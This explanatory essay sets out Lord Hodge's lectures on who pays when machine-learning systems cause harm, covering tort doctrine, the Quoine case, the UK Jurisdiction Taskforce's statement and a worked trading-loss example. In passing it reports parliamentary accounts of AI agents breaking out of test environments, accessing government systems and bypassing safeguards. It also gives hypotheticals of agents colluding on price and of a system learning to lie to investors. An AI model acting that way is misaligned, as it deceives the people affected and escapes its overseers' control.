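# Lord Hodge on liability for harm caused by autonomous and machine-learning systems

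## Who is Lord Hodge, and what has he said about harm caused by machines?

Patrick Stewart Hodge, Lord Hodge, is a Scottish judge who sat on the Supreme Court of the United Kingdom from 2013 to 2025. Between 2018 and 2023 he gave four lectures, in Shanghai, Edinburgh, London and Leicester, on what new technology would mean for the law. Each contains a passage, the longest about two pages, on the problem of who has to pay when a computer system that has learned its own way of working makes a decision and somebody suffers a loss. Hodge mostly asked questions and listed options. He ruled one out and thought that legislators rather than judges would have to choose among the rest.

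He trained in Scots law and joined the Faculty of Advocates, the Scottish bar, in 1983. From 1997 to 2003 he worked part-time at the Scottish Law Commission, which prepares proposals for law reform, and in 2005 he became a judge in Scotland. Much of his work there concerned business. A biography from the Hong Kong Government (2020) has him joining the Commercial Court in 2008 and becoming Principal Commercial and Companies Judge in 2011. The UK Supreme Court's *Lord Hodge*, the official biography, gives 1 October 2013 as the date he became a Justice and January 2020 for his promotion to Deputy President, the Court's second most senior post. He chose 31 December 2025 as his retirement date a year in advance, according to the JCPC's *Deputy President, The Right Hon Lord Hodge, to retire*. (The JCPC is the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a separate court on which the Supreme Court's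 judges also sit.)

### What a judge's lecture counts for

None of the four lectures is law, even though a very senior judge gave them. In *The scope of judicial law-making in the common law tradition*, a lecture in Hamburg on a different subject, Hodge (2019) explained that the *ratio decidendi* of a case binds later courts. This is the ruling the judge needed to make to settle the point of law that the parties were arguing about. A judge's other remarks in the same judgment may persuade later judges, but they do not bind them. A lecture is even further from binding law, because it has no parties and no case to decide.

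Lectures can still influence the law. In Hamburg, Hodge said that senior judges' writings outside court had doubtless encouraged some of the litigation through which the law then developed, for example in unjust enrichment, the rules that make people give back gains they have no right to keep. But when the House of Lords Constitution Committee asked him about the cost and delay of going to court, he said that neither he nor the Court's President had any official standing on the matter beyond what they could say in lectures (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). The same limit applies to his remarks about machines.

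### The legal terms

Hodge's passages on liability are about tort, which Scots lawyers call delict. In *The Law and AI*, Hodge (2023) explained to the non-lawyers in his Leicester audience that tort covers the obligations people owe each other because the law imposes them, as opposed to those they accept by contract. For example, a driver who knocks down a cyclist may have to pay compensation even though the two have no contract.

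Whether the driver has to pay usually depends on fault. Fault-based liability arises only if the defendant was careless or meant to cause harm. Its most familiar form is negligence, which means causing foreseeable harm to someone by failing to take the reasonable care one owes them. Strict liability, or no-fault liability, arises from the harm itself, however careful the defendant was. An employer, for instance, must pay for many of the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Under product liability, the producer of a defective product must likewise pay for the harm it causes, even if the producer was careful.

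If a bank's trading program makes a run of bizarre decisions and a stranger loses money, a fault-based rule requires the stranger to find a person who was careless or malicious and connect that person's conduct to the loss. Under a strict rule, the stranger doesn't have to show carelessness, but there is still the question of who should be liable, which might be the program's developer, its owner, or the operator that uses it in its business. Lawyers use "attribution" to mean treating an act, a decision or a state of mind as that of a particular person. Hodge used "attribution" or "attribute" in all four lectures.

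### What he means by AI

Hodge (2018), in *Financial Technology*, the Shanghai lecture, defined artificial intelligence as computer systems that can perform tasks which have traditionally needed human intelligence, or tasks that lie beyond it. He kept that definition, with small changes of wording, for the next five years. Hodge (2019), in *The Potential and Perils of Financial Technology*, the Edinburgh lecture, quoted a different definition from Jacob Turner's book *Robot Rules*, in which AI is the ability of a non-natural entity to make choices by an evaluative process. Hodge did not object to Turner's definition, but he wanted one that plainly covered machines that outperform people, such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

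This definition is too broad to be very useful for questions of liability. A pocket calculator performs a task that once needed human intelligence, and nobody thinks tort law must change because of calculators. The difficulty comes from machine learning. Hodge took his account of it from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. On that account, machine learning involves algorithms (sequences of steps for solving a problem) that improve automatically through experience, with little or no human intervention.

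He contrasted this with the "smart contract", a contract written in computer code that carries itself out. At its simplest, it is a rule that if X happens, the computer does Y, and he compared it to a vending machine. People who agree to use such a rule can know in advance what it will do, but they may not know what a system that has adjusted itself through experience will do. In Shanghai he warned that financial institutions and their regulators might not understand how their machines had reached a trading decision, and that it might then be unclear who was responsible for the losses.

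### Shanghai, October 2018

Hodge gave the first lecture on 26 October 2018 at the East China University of Political Science and Law. Most of it concerns Bitcoin and the shared digital ledgers behind it, and it digresses into the history of speculative bubbles, including Dutch tulips and the South Sea Company. Two short paragraphs near the end discuss liability outside contract.

Lord Hodge said that liability in tort can come from an intention to harm someone, or from foresight of harm, together with a causal link between what a person did or failed to do and the harm. Both routes depend on a human state of mind. He then asked whom the law would find at fault if a computer's decision caused the harm, how it would find a causal link to any human being's acts, and who would be responsible for the decision. He said legislation might impose liability either on the developers of AI used in finance,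 as it might on the makers of driverless cars, or on those who choose to use the technology. He expressed no preference between these options, but said the questions would need answers as the practical uses became clearer.

### Edinburgh, March 2019

Less than five months later, on 14 March 2019, he gave the first Edinburgh FinTech (financial technology) Law Lecture at the University of Edinburgh. In this lecture, his fullest treatment of the subject, he took a firmer tone and said outright that tort law would need revision to deal with harm done by machines.

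Finance is peculiar, he explained, because two banks that let AI systems deal with each other can settle in their contract who bears the loss if a system goes wrong, but outsiders, of whom there may be a great many, have no such contract. According to figures he cited, automated trading made up 55% of trades in United States equity markets and 40% in European ones. He repeated a warning from the Financial Stability Board about "herding", in which traders adopt similar machine-learning strategies and so amplify a shock. A pension fund that loses money in the resulting market fall may never have dealt with any of the firms whose systems made it worse, in which case any claim it has must be in tort, in unjust enrichment or under a statute.

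When a trading system goes wrong, people mostly lose money, whereas the main worry with a driverless car is injury and property damage, for which Parliament had already passed an Act in 2018. Lawyers call a financial loss that does not follow from injury or physical damage "pure economic loss", and courts are wary of it. Some of this caution is justified because, as Hodge pointed out in Edinburgh, the law allows traders to make their competitors poorer by lawful trading. A financial loss therefore does not by itself show that anyone did wrong. Hodge asked how one would define an economic wrong when the act was that of an autonomous machine. In Hamburg later that year, he noted that judges had limited the circumstances in which a negligent person must pay for pure economic loss.

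The Edinburgh passage introduced most of the other points that people associate with him. He observed that some torts depend on what the defendant intended or knew, which is difficult to apply to a computer. He left open, as a question of policy, whether liability should be strict or limited to risks that a person could reasonably have foreseen. The only idea he rejected, as "a non-starter", was a compensation fund paid for by a levy or by taxes, on the model of New Zealand's scheme for personal injuries. He was more favourable to compulsory third-party insurance, which the law requires someone to hold so that outsiders they harm can be paid. He also suggested exploring whether a machine could have legal personality, the capacity to hold rights, owe duties and be sued in its own name, as a company can.

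Hodge thought it impracticable for judges to extend the law of tort to machines case by case, even though judges made most of that law. Judges can properly fill gaps in the law, but he thought the changes needed here were larger than that. They required consultation and policy-making across several disciplines, which a court cannot do while resolving a dispute between two parties. His title asked whether the law could adapt to cope, and he answered that it could, through legislation.

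### London, March 2020

Hodge was Deputy President by the time he gave his next lecture, to government lawyers at Dover House in London on 10 March 2020. His subject had widened from finance to technology in general.

In *Technology and the Law*, Hodge (2020) recalled that a young computer scientist had approached him the month before, after he gave a lecture at a conference in Aberdeen on cybersecurity in the North Sea. The man said that he and other developers were under market pressure to produce software very quickly. People needed the software for good reasons, but he worried that everyone was overlooking the harm it might do and about legal liability if that harm occurred.

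Hodge did not say what he had told him, and he did not return to the story when he reached tort. The story is still relevant because the worry in it is fairly conventional. A developer who rushes out software while already suspecting that it could do damage is close to the ordinary case of negligence, whether or not the software taught itself anything.

In London, Hodge asked again whether the developer or the user should be liable, but he also asked "is it fair to hold humans liable at all" if AI systems write their own algorithms. He did not say that it was unfair. In Shanghai and Edinburgh he had assumed that some person or organisation would pay and had asked which, though in Edinburgh he had also raised the idea of making the machine itself a legal person. In London he mentioned, as "one possibility", that an AI system might have legal personality together with compulsory insurance against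 harm caused without fault. He added that a body of law on allocating liability would have to develop as well, or instead.

Hodge now asked who should answer for a machine's biases as well as its decisions. He had in mind cases such as the recruitment software that Amazon developed at its Edinburgh office in 2014 and later withdrew because it had learned to favour male candidates. Amazon's developers noticed the skewed shortlists themselves, but Hodge said that the people and businesses scored by companies' rating systems have little chance of finding an error or getting redress for it, because the code is nearly always confidential.

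However, the London passage on tort is shorter than the Edinburgh one. It omits the explicit choice between strict liability and foresight, and the rejection of a New Zealand-style fund. Hodge's reasoning about the options is in the Edinburgh passage, from 2019.

### Leicester, November 2023

Hodge gave the last of the four lectures at De Montfort University in Leicester on 30 November 2023. Its passage on tort repeats the London one almost word for word. He added malfunctions to the decisions and biases for which somebody might be liable, and clarified that those who choose to use AI systems are their operators. He again raised the question about systems that write their own algorithms but left it unanswered.

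The new material is in the pages around the tort passage. ChatGPT had appeared since the London lecture, and Hodge described generative AI, which produces text, images, music or computer code in response to an instruction. He thought it posed particular problems because it could create new things and tended to confabulate, or make things up. He did not add a separate question about it to the tort passage, but he expected combinations of these models to learn from each exchange with a user. If he is right, the system that eventually causes harm may differ from the one its developer released, which makes the London question harder to dismiss.

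Hodge mentioned that some experts had called for a pause in AI development because they believed it posed a significant risk to humanity. He said he was not qualified to comment on whether such existential threats existed. He said he would be "less ambitious", and turned to adapting existing law and to how lawyers and courts use technology.

He also reported what governments were doing. He found British efforts to scrutinise AI systems before they cause harm promising, but said it was still vital to deal with the wider legal questions. The European Commission had addressed liability more directly in a directive it proposed in September 2022. The directive would have created a rebuttable presumption of a causal link between a defendant's fault and the output of an AI system, though only in specific circumstances. This would have helped with one of the questions Hodge had been asking since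 Shanghai, how to connect a human being's conduct with a computer's decision, but it would still have required a human being to be at fault.

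## Why are fault, intention and knowledge hard to find in a machine's decision?

Most torts require a person to have been careless, to have meant harm, or to have known that a statement was false. When a bank's trading system has taught itself how to trade, there may be nobody who meets these requirements. Hodge took the torts in turn, and the problem is much more serious in some than in others. English lawyers have since given him a fairly good answer for negligence, but they have less to offer where the tort depends on intention or knowledge.

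### Negligence, the economic torts and fraud

The modern law of negligence comes from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1932. May Donoghue said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a snail in it. She had no contract with the manufacturer, but the Lords held that he could owe her a duty of care. Under Lord Atkin's test, people must take reasonable care to avoid acts that they can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure their neighbours. By "neighbours" he meant those so closely and directly affected that one ought to have them in mind. In Edinburgh, Hodge said that foresight and proximity had fixed the boundaries of liability in many contexts, and asked how anyone could develop similar concepts for machines.

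Lord Hodge did not think a standard of good behaviour for computers would be enough. English judges traditionally judge carelessness by comparison with "the man on the Clapham omnibus", an imaginary ordinary person, and Hodge joked about replacing him with a reasonable bot on a San Francisco tramcar. A court could use that standard to decide whether a machine performed badly, but not who should pay. Hodge made a similar point using the Roman jurist Ulpian, who told people to injure no one and to give everyone his due. A machine can fail to do both, but it is unclear how a court should compensate the victim.

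Lord Hodge listed the economic torts of intentionally harming someone by unlawful means, inducing a breach of contract, and conspiracy, and said they required an intention to cause harm. (For inducing a breach, English courts ask more precisely whether the defendant knew of the contract and intended someone to break it.) Lawful trading also makes competitors poorer, so if judges dropped the mental element to make these torts cover machines' decisions, they would risk making ordinary competition unlawful.

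Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing system learns that suppliers will sell scarce parts for a small premium, including parts they have promised to someone else. A human buyer who knew about the other contract and pressed the supplier to break it would commit a tort. The system has only learned that premiums work, and its owner may never learn of the other contract. Conspiracy is just as hard to apply because it requires people to combine. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, gives a hypothetical example in which AI agents from two competing firms collude on price without either firm knowing. A court could look for an agreement between two sales managers who did the same.

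Fraud depends on what the person making a false statement knew or believed. Hodge asked how the law could impose liability for fraud when a computer had acted autonomously. He asked again in Leicester, where he extended the question to malfunctions. He did not offer an answer on either occasion.

### Why contract is easier, up to a point

Contracts also depend on intention, but Hodge thought that simple programs would cause very little trouble there, because English and Scots judges assess intention objectively. They ask what a reasonable observer would conclude from the parties' words and conduct, not what either party privately had in mind. On this view, people who agree to trade through an "if-then" program have agreed to whatever the program's logic produces. Hodge attached two conditions: somebody must be able to explain the program to judges who, like him, may know little computer science,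 and the parties must have understood what kind of arrangement they were entering.

He was much less confident about machines that learn, since two of them dealing with each other might generate a transaction that neither owner had imagined. In Edinburgh he wondered whether an owner could then say that they had not agreed to it. The alternative was to hold people who willingly use such machines to whatever bargains the machines make. He left the question open, but warned that there might be chaos if financial institutions could abandon such transactions. In 2019 he conceded that all this might sound fanciful. By 2025 AI agents were already on the market, according to the Law Commission, which thought a traveller's agent might soon negotiate a room and its price with a hotel's agent.

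Holding users to the contracts their machines make is a stretch, but it can be justified because a firm that switches on a trading system has at least agreed to trade. The same step is much harder to justify in tort, because a firm does not intend to defraud customers merely by switching on a system that writes to them, even if the system misleads some of them.

### *Quoine v B2C2*

In a footnote to the contract part of his Leicester lecture, Hodge cited a Singapore case to illustrate the problems that technology creates when one party makes a mistake. He didn't discuss the case, in which the judges had to decide whose knowledge counts when two computers make a contract and no human is watching.

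Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making there, placing a steady supply of buy and sell orders so that other people could trade. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine changed some passwords on 13 April 2017 and overlooked the changes its own trading program needed as a result. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade Ether for Bitcoin. The existing orders ran down over the next six days.

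Two customers were trading with Ether they had borrowed from Quoine. On 19 April the shortage of orders led the exchange's software to calculate that they might not be able to repay, and it began buying Ether on their behalf at the best price available. Soon that price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose own software was also short of data. Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of B2C2's software, had foreseen that the order book might one day be empty, so he had programmed a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether to ensure that the program always had a price to use. The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,093 Bitcoin, when at the market rate it would have received about 12.

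Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had been mistaken about the price. At common law such a mistake makes a contract void only if the other side actually knew about it. Singapore's judges can also set a contract aside in equity, a more flexible body of rules, if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening.

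The majority, four of the five judges according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), decided to examine the programmer's state of mind because B2C2's program was deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same input and could not develop responses of its own, so a judge could work backwards from the trade to the person who had chosen the rule behind it. The majority did not require Boonen to have predicted this particular accident, remarking, "Programmers are not expected to be prophets." They asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and had set out to exploit that.

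The majority would also have counted knowledge gained after Boonen wrote the code, if he or anyone else running the program had discovered such a mistake and left the program on to profit from it. The evidence showed no such knowledge at either stage. Boonen had cut the fallback price from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that he had chosen it mainly to keep the software running, and had never seen a real possibility that anyone would trade at it. B2C2 therefore won on the contract claim. The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about the circumstances in which they were trading, not about the terms of the contracts, which was a second obstacle to Quoine's defence.

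The fifth judge, Lord Mance, a former Deputy President of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought that a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so he would have allowed the trades to be undone in equity. The majority considered this test artificial because the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms, and it saw no reason to imagine that they had taken one.

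### When the program has learned

The majority's method depends on being able to ask why somebody programmed a particular output, and Boonen could answer that question. If B2C2's software had learned over millions of trades that quoting absurd prices in a thin market occasionally pays extremely well, there would have been no such decision to ask him about. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake, uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the question of whose mental state is relevant when a non-deterministic system makes a contract with no human involved.

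But whether a person chose the response is probably a better test than whether the program is deterministic. Once developers stop training a neural network, they can run it so that it always gives the same output for the same input, yet none of them may be able to explain that output. There may also be no single programmer to examine. The Law Commission describes supply chains in which one company trains a general model, another prepares extra data, a third adapts the model to a task and a fourth puts it to use.

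Part of the majority's rule still works despite these difficulties. A firm that learns what its system is doing and leaves it running has knowledge in the ordinary sense, however the system came to behave that way. Mance's approach works better, since it doesn't require anyone to have known anything when the machines dealt. But it suits a claim to reverse a windfall more than a claim for fraud, because it would be harsh to call Boonen dishonest on the basis of what a hypothetical trader would have noticed.

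### The Taskforce's reply on negligence

The strongest reply to Hodge came on 7 July 2026, six months after he retired, when the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final legal statement on liability for AI harms. The taskforce is backed by the Ministry of Justice and explains how English law applies to new technology. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, including Jacob Turner, whose book Hodge had quoted in Edinburgh. The statement covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales.

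The Taskforce's statement does not bind any court, as the law firm Mills & Reeve points out, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The statement does not cover Scotland, where Hodge gave his fullest lecture, though that probably matters little for negligence because *Donoghue*, the leading case, was Scottish.

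The Taskforce looks for fault in the people who built an AI system, chose it and put it to work, because the system itself is not a legal person and cannot be negligent. A court can ask whether each of those people took reasonable care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary, gives the Taskforce's example of a radiologist who uses AI to read scans. The radiologist owes the patient the same duty as one who reads them by eye. The tool's developer may also owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would struggle to spot them and that patients would suffer. If the tool was built on someone else's general-purpose model, the developer of that model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee.

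This means nobody needs to work out how to hold a machine to a duty to injure no one, as Hodge had asked. It therefore answers much of what he said about negligence.

Foreseeability is also less of an obstacle than it may seem. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers had designed it to avoid people, it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests, and no one can find out why it hurt the infant. The makers could argue that the injury was unforeseeable, but English judges don't require a defendant to have foreseen the exact mechanism, and even a very small risk can be foreseeable. It is easy to foresee that a robot moving around a house might somehow hurt a child. The Commission also sees a danger that all harm from such systems might count as foreseeable because, with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected".

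The makers might still escape liability because they had taken every reasonable precaution. The infant would then go without compensation because nobody was at fault, as can happen in any fault-based system. The law of negligence can't settle whether that is acceptable, which is a question about strict liability.

### Proving the causal link

On causation, Hodge asked how a court would connect a person's acts with a computer's decision. Judges normally ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks this test will often work, but accepts that it may fail where nobody kept the necessary records or nobody can reconstruct what the system did.

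Whether a claimant needs to know why a program acted as it did depends on what the defendant did wrong. Suppose a bank's trading program loses a client's money, and a careful bank would have set a limit that halted trading after the first heavy losses. The client doesn't need to know why the program made those trades, because the limit would have stopped the trading whatever the reason. If the client instead complains that the developer trained the program on bad data, the client has to show that better data would have led to different trades, which may be impossible.

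The Taskforce suggests several ways to handle the harder cases. Experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards and compare the results. A judge could draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records had created the uncertainty. Whittaker, a solicitor who sat on the Taskforce's expert group, describes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* another approach that the Taskforce added after its public consultation. A court may sometimes ask whether the defendant's conduct materially contributed to the damage, even if it was not by itself a "but for" cause.

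*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) goes further. Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and medical experts could not determine whose asbestos had caused their cancers. The House of Lords allowed the claims because each employer's breach had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce suggests that judges might take a similar approach where proof of causation is systematically impossible. However, courts have not used *Fairchild* outside personal injury, and Hodge was mostly worried about financial loss. Applying it to trading losses would extend the law considerably.

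A defendant could also argue that the machine's unpredicted behaviour was an intervening cause, meaning a new event that breaks the chain between the carelessness and the harm. Whittaker reports that the Taskforce thinks developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable. That seems right for systems that firms buy because they act without supervision. But A&O Shearman report that the Taskforce also concedes that judges may struggle to hold providers liable for the more autonomous systems unless tort law develops further, and Hodge had doubted that judges could develop it.

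None of this is much help to an outsider, such as a pension fund, that loses money when other firms' systems amplify a market fall. Its main problem is that courts are cautious about pure economic loss and reluctant to impose a duty of care towards an indefinite class of people. The fund would face the same obstacle if human traders had panicked, so some of the difficulty Hodge attributed to machines comes from how the law treats financial loss.

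### False statements that no human checked

For deceit, the Taskforce again looks for a human state of mind. According to A&O Shearman, someone must have known the statement was false, not believed it, or been reckless about whether it was true, and must have intended others to act on it. That person need not have read the message, but must have been sufficiently involved in deploying the system or setting its parameters or objectives. A manager who tells a chatbot to lie about a product's safety record is therefore as fraudulent as one who writes the lies personally.

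The Law Commission gives a harder example. A company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign if it makes false statements about the company's products, and it starts making them. No human checks the messages before they go out. It is a crime under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to induce someone to enter an investment agreement. The company can hardly have known about statements that none of its staff had read. To show recklessness, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company was aware of a risk of false statements and unreasonably took it. The Commission thinks this may be difficult if the risk seemed remote when the company deployed the system.

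It may be less difficult than the Commission suggests. The same paper observes that AI models routinely produce false information, and that lawyers relying on them have repeatedly cited non-existent cases in court. A company that sends investors text from such a model without reading it would struggle to claim it had never considered that the text might be false. It would have a better chance of arguing that it had tested the system well and that the remaining risk was reasonable to take.

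The Commission's example concerns a crime, but an investor who sued for deceit would meet a similar problem. Since *Derry v Peek* in 1889, English judges have held that an honest belief, however foolish, is a defence to deceit. An executive who sincerely trusted the software was at worst careless. An executive who did not care whether the messages were true may be liable, and so may one who received complaints and left the system running. The majority in *Quoine* would similarly have counted knowledge that B2C2 acquired later.

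Investors in this position might do better to sue for negligent misstatement. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information from its website chatbot, although the airline argued that the chatbot acted autonomously. The New Law Journal discusses that case but says fraudulent intent is still difficult to prove when no human was involved in producing the information. Suing for negligence instead of deceit can mean recovering much less money, because damages for deceit are not limited to losses that the defendant could have foreseen.

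### What remains of the economic torts

The Taskforce left out the economic torts and, as Whittaker notes, the formation of contracts by AI. This is understandable in a statement about harm that nobody intended, but Hodge's difficulty is greatest in these areas. Judging the humans around the machine works well for negligence, because people can build or use a system carelessly, but badly for a tort that requires an intention none of them had.

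One possible response is to impose no liability in such cases. The Law Commission points out that plenty of harm already goes uncompensated, and that a gap in liability is a problem only if it defeats the purpose of liability. The economic torts are narrow to protect competition, so perhaps a firm that intended no harm should not be liable.

This is too generous to the firm. When an employee commits one of these torts at work, the employee's intention is enough to make the act a wrong, and the employer generally has to pay for it. Whittaker explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system in this way, because the system is not a person and commits no tort. So the manufacturer has to pay if its human buyer knowingly persuades a supplier to break its contract with a rival, but it probably owes the rival nothing if it replaces the buyer with software that learns to get the same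 parts by the same means and nobody at the firm finds out.

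## Should the developer, the operator or the owner pay, and only if at fault?

Making that manufacturer pay its rival would take a new rule, and Hodge set out in Edinburgh two choices its drafters would face. The first is whether the machine's producer should pay, as under product liability, or its owner or operator. The second is whether they should pay for any harm the machine causes, or only if "a natural person could reasonably have foreseen the risk of harm". (A natural person is a human being, not a company.) Either standard could apply to any of these payers. Hodge found no ready-made answers in the common law.

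### Which losses are wrongs?

Hodge thought that someone would have to define which losses count as wrongs before deciding who should pay and whether fault is required. A car that breaks someone's leg has clearly done harm. But if a trading system sells a bond because it is overpriced, the other holders lose money, and a human trader who did the same would owe them nothing. A bank liable for every loss its system caused would have to compensate everyone who lost money because the system traded better than they did.

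The definition of a wrong matters most under strict liability. People who sue in negligence must show a duty of care and a careless act, which excludes most claims for lost profits. Strict liability would remove those requirements, so only the definition would exclude such claims.

It seems more promising for legislators to look at the trading itself and its effect on the market than to ask whether a human who made the same trades would have committed a tort, because the economic torts depend on what the human intended. Under British rules on market manipulation, a firm can already be in breach if its trading gives a false impression of demand or holds a price at an artificial level, even if nobody intended this. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, enforces these rules. Investors generally can't sue under them, so Parliament would still have to decide whether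 the victims should get compensation.

### Developer, operator or owner?

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights argued for making developers pay. They complained that large technology companies were far too free to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses often have less power and money and are worse placed to identify risks. They wanted whoever can best prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

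This argument is stronger for a small shop with an off-the-shelf chatbot than for a bank. A bank decides how much money its trading system may risk, watches its positions, can turn it off and keeps the profits. An outsider can probably find out which bank made the trades, but may have no idea who wrote the software. In finance the operator therefore looks like the better defendant, even though it may understand how the system works no better than its victims do.

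Developers can also object that they don't know everything their customers will do with a system, or what it will learn later. Liability might bankrupt them too. In Edinburgh, Hodge mentioned a fear that financial markets would come to depend on so few technology suppliers that the insolvency of a large one could disrupt those markets. A very large judgment against such a supplier might make it insolvent.

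The owner is the weakest candidate for liability. Software companies usually license their programs and keep the title, so the owner is often the developer. A finance company that owns a machine and leases it out may have no say in how anyone uses it.

The developer and the operator can also shift the cost between themselves by contract. The Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI, according to A&O Shearman. If Parliament made banks liable, a bank could ask its developer to promise reimbursement. Which company is liable matters less to two well-advised companies than to the person harmed, who needs a defendant with enough money. Parliament could also make both companies liable to that person for the whole loss and let them divide it afterwards. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 already does this when several companies are liable for the same damage.

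### Foresight or strict liability?

Read literally, Hodge's foresight standard is wider than negligence. It requires a foreseeable risk but not carelessness, so a bank that foresaw a danger and took every sensible precaution might still have to pay.

English judges already apply a rule like this. Under *Rylands v Fletcher*, a Victorian case, people are strictly liable when something dangerous escapes from their land. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery had seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole. The House of Lords held that taking care was no defence under *Rylands*, but that the tannery had to pay only if it could have foreseen that kind of damage. The tannery won because it could not have foreseen the damage at the time.

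A foresight limit protects people from paying for harm that nobody could have foreseen, but it might not protect AI companies for long. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. After such incidents, a developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent going beyond its instructions. As these incidents accumulate, the limit excludes less harm and the rule comes closer to strict liability.

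Under strict liability, victims don't need to reconstruct what the defendant knew or which precautions it should have taken. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to ask whether it should use a risky system at all, whereas under negligence a company that runs such a system carefully doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. But a company that must pay however careful it was may abandon systems that do far more good than harm.

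### Is it fair to hold humans liable?

In *Fintech and the law*, published on the website Legal Futures, Andrew Dunkley, then head of analytics at the law firm BLM, replied to Hodge's Edinburgh lecture. He thought it a mistake to regard any AI as independent of its designers, which offers an answer to Hodge's London question about systems that write their own algorithms. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned from games it generated itself. Its designers still had to encode the rules of Go, so it cannot cheat, because illegal moves are not among its options. If a rogue programmer allowed illegal moves and the program learned to cheat, the programmer would be responsible.

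But commerce has no complete rulebook like Go's, and nobody can list for a purchasing system every contract it must not disturb. Dunkley thought an AI could breach a contract only if its designers had taught it that breach was sometimes a valid option. The incidents the MPs reported make this hard to believe, since probably nobody had taught those agents that breaking out was acceptable.

Dunkley is still right that people chose to build these systems and use them. That doesn't prove they were at fault, but it may justify strict liability, much as employers are liable for what their staff do at work. If the bank and the developer don't pay, the loss stays with the victim, who had even less to do with the system. Hodge's question is strongest for a developer whose customer has retrained the system, and very weak for an operator that was making money from it.

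### An invented example: who pays for a £500 million loss?

Suppose a software company builds a self-learning trading system and licenses it to a bank. After some months the system learns that heavy selling late in the day pushes down the price of a thinly traded bond, which it can buy back for less. The bank has not capped how much the system can sell in an hour, as a careful bank would have. One afternoon the price collapses. A pension fund has borrowed against its holding of the same bond, and its lender demands repayment. The fund has to sell at the low price and loses £500 million. It has never dealt with the bank or the developer, and nobody at either company knew what the system had learned.

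The last four rules below are hypothetical. They would apply only if Parliament had made this kind of trading a wrong and had allowed claims for purely financial loss.

| Rule | Who pays | What the fund must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as it stands | Probably nobody, so the fund bears the loss | That the bank or the developer owed it a duty of care, was careless and caused the loss |
| Consumer Protection Act 1987, as it stands | Nobody, so the fund bears the loss | That a defective product caused injury or damage to private property, which did not happen |
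| New strict liability for producers | The developer | That the system was defective and the defect caused the loss |
| New liability for operators, limited to foreseeable risks | The bank | That the system's trades caused the loss and a human being could have foreseen the risk |
| New strict liability for operators | The bank | That the system's trades caused the loss |
| New strict liability for owners | Whoever holds title, probably the developer | That the system's trades caused the loss |

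In negligence, the fund can show that the bank was careless and that a cap would have prevented the crash, but it would have difficulty showing that the bank owed it a duty of care. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's summary of the Taskforce's draft statement, explains that claimants can generally recover pure economic loss only if they had a "special relationship" with a defendant who had assumed responsibility towards them. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* quotes the draft as saying that this relationship "will generally (but not always) involve a contract". The fund had no contract with the bank and did not rely on it, so its claim against the bank is weak, and its claim against the developer is weaker.

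An economic argument for this limit is that when the fund sells at the bottom, somebody else gains by buying cheaply, whereas nobody gains from a broken leg. If the bank paid the whole £500 million, it would be paying for more than the harm to society. But the bank was itself one of the buyers, so Parliament could at least make it give up what it gained, which may be much less than the fund lost.

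Under strict liability for producers, the fund would have to explain what was wrong with a system that was making money for its user. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) summarises a more general problem identified by Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University. The usual test for a defect suits products in a fixed condition, but products with AI in them exhibit "behavior". The legal standards for judging how people behave belong to fault-based liability. A court that asked whether the trading system had behaved reasonably would therefore bring back something close to negligence.

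If operators paid only for foreseeable risks, the bank would argue that nobody could have predicted this tactic. The fund would reply that anyone could see that a program selling heavily in a thin market might crash a price. The fund should win if judges describe the risk as broadly as they do in negligence.

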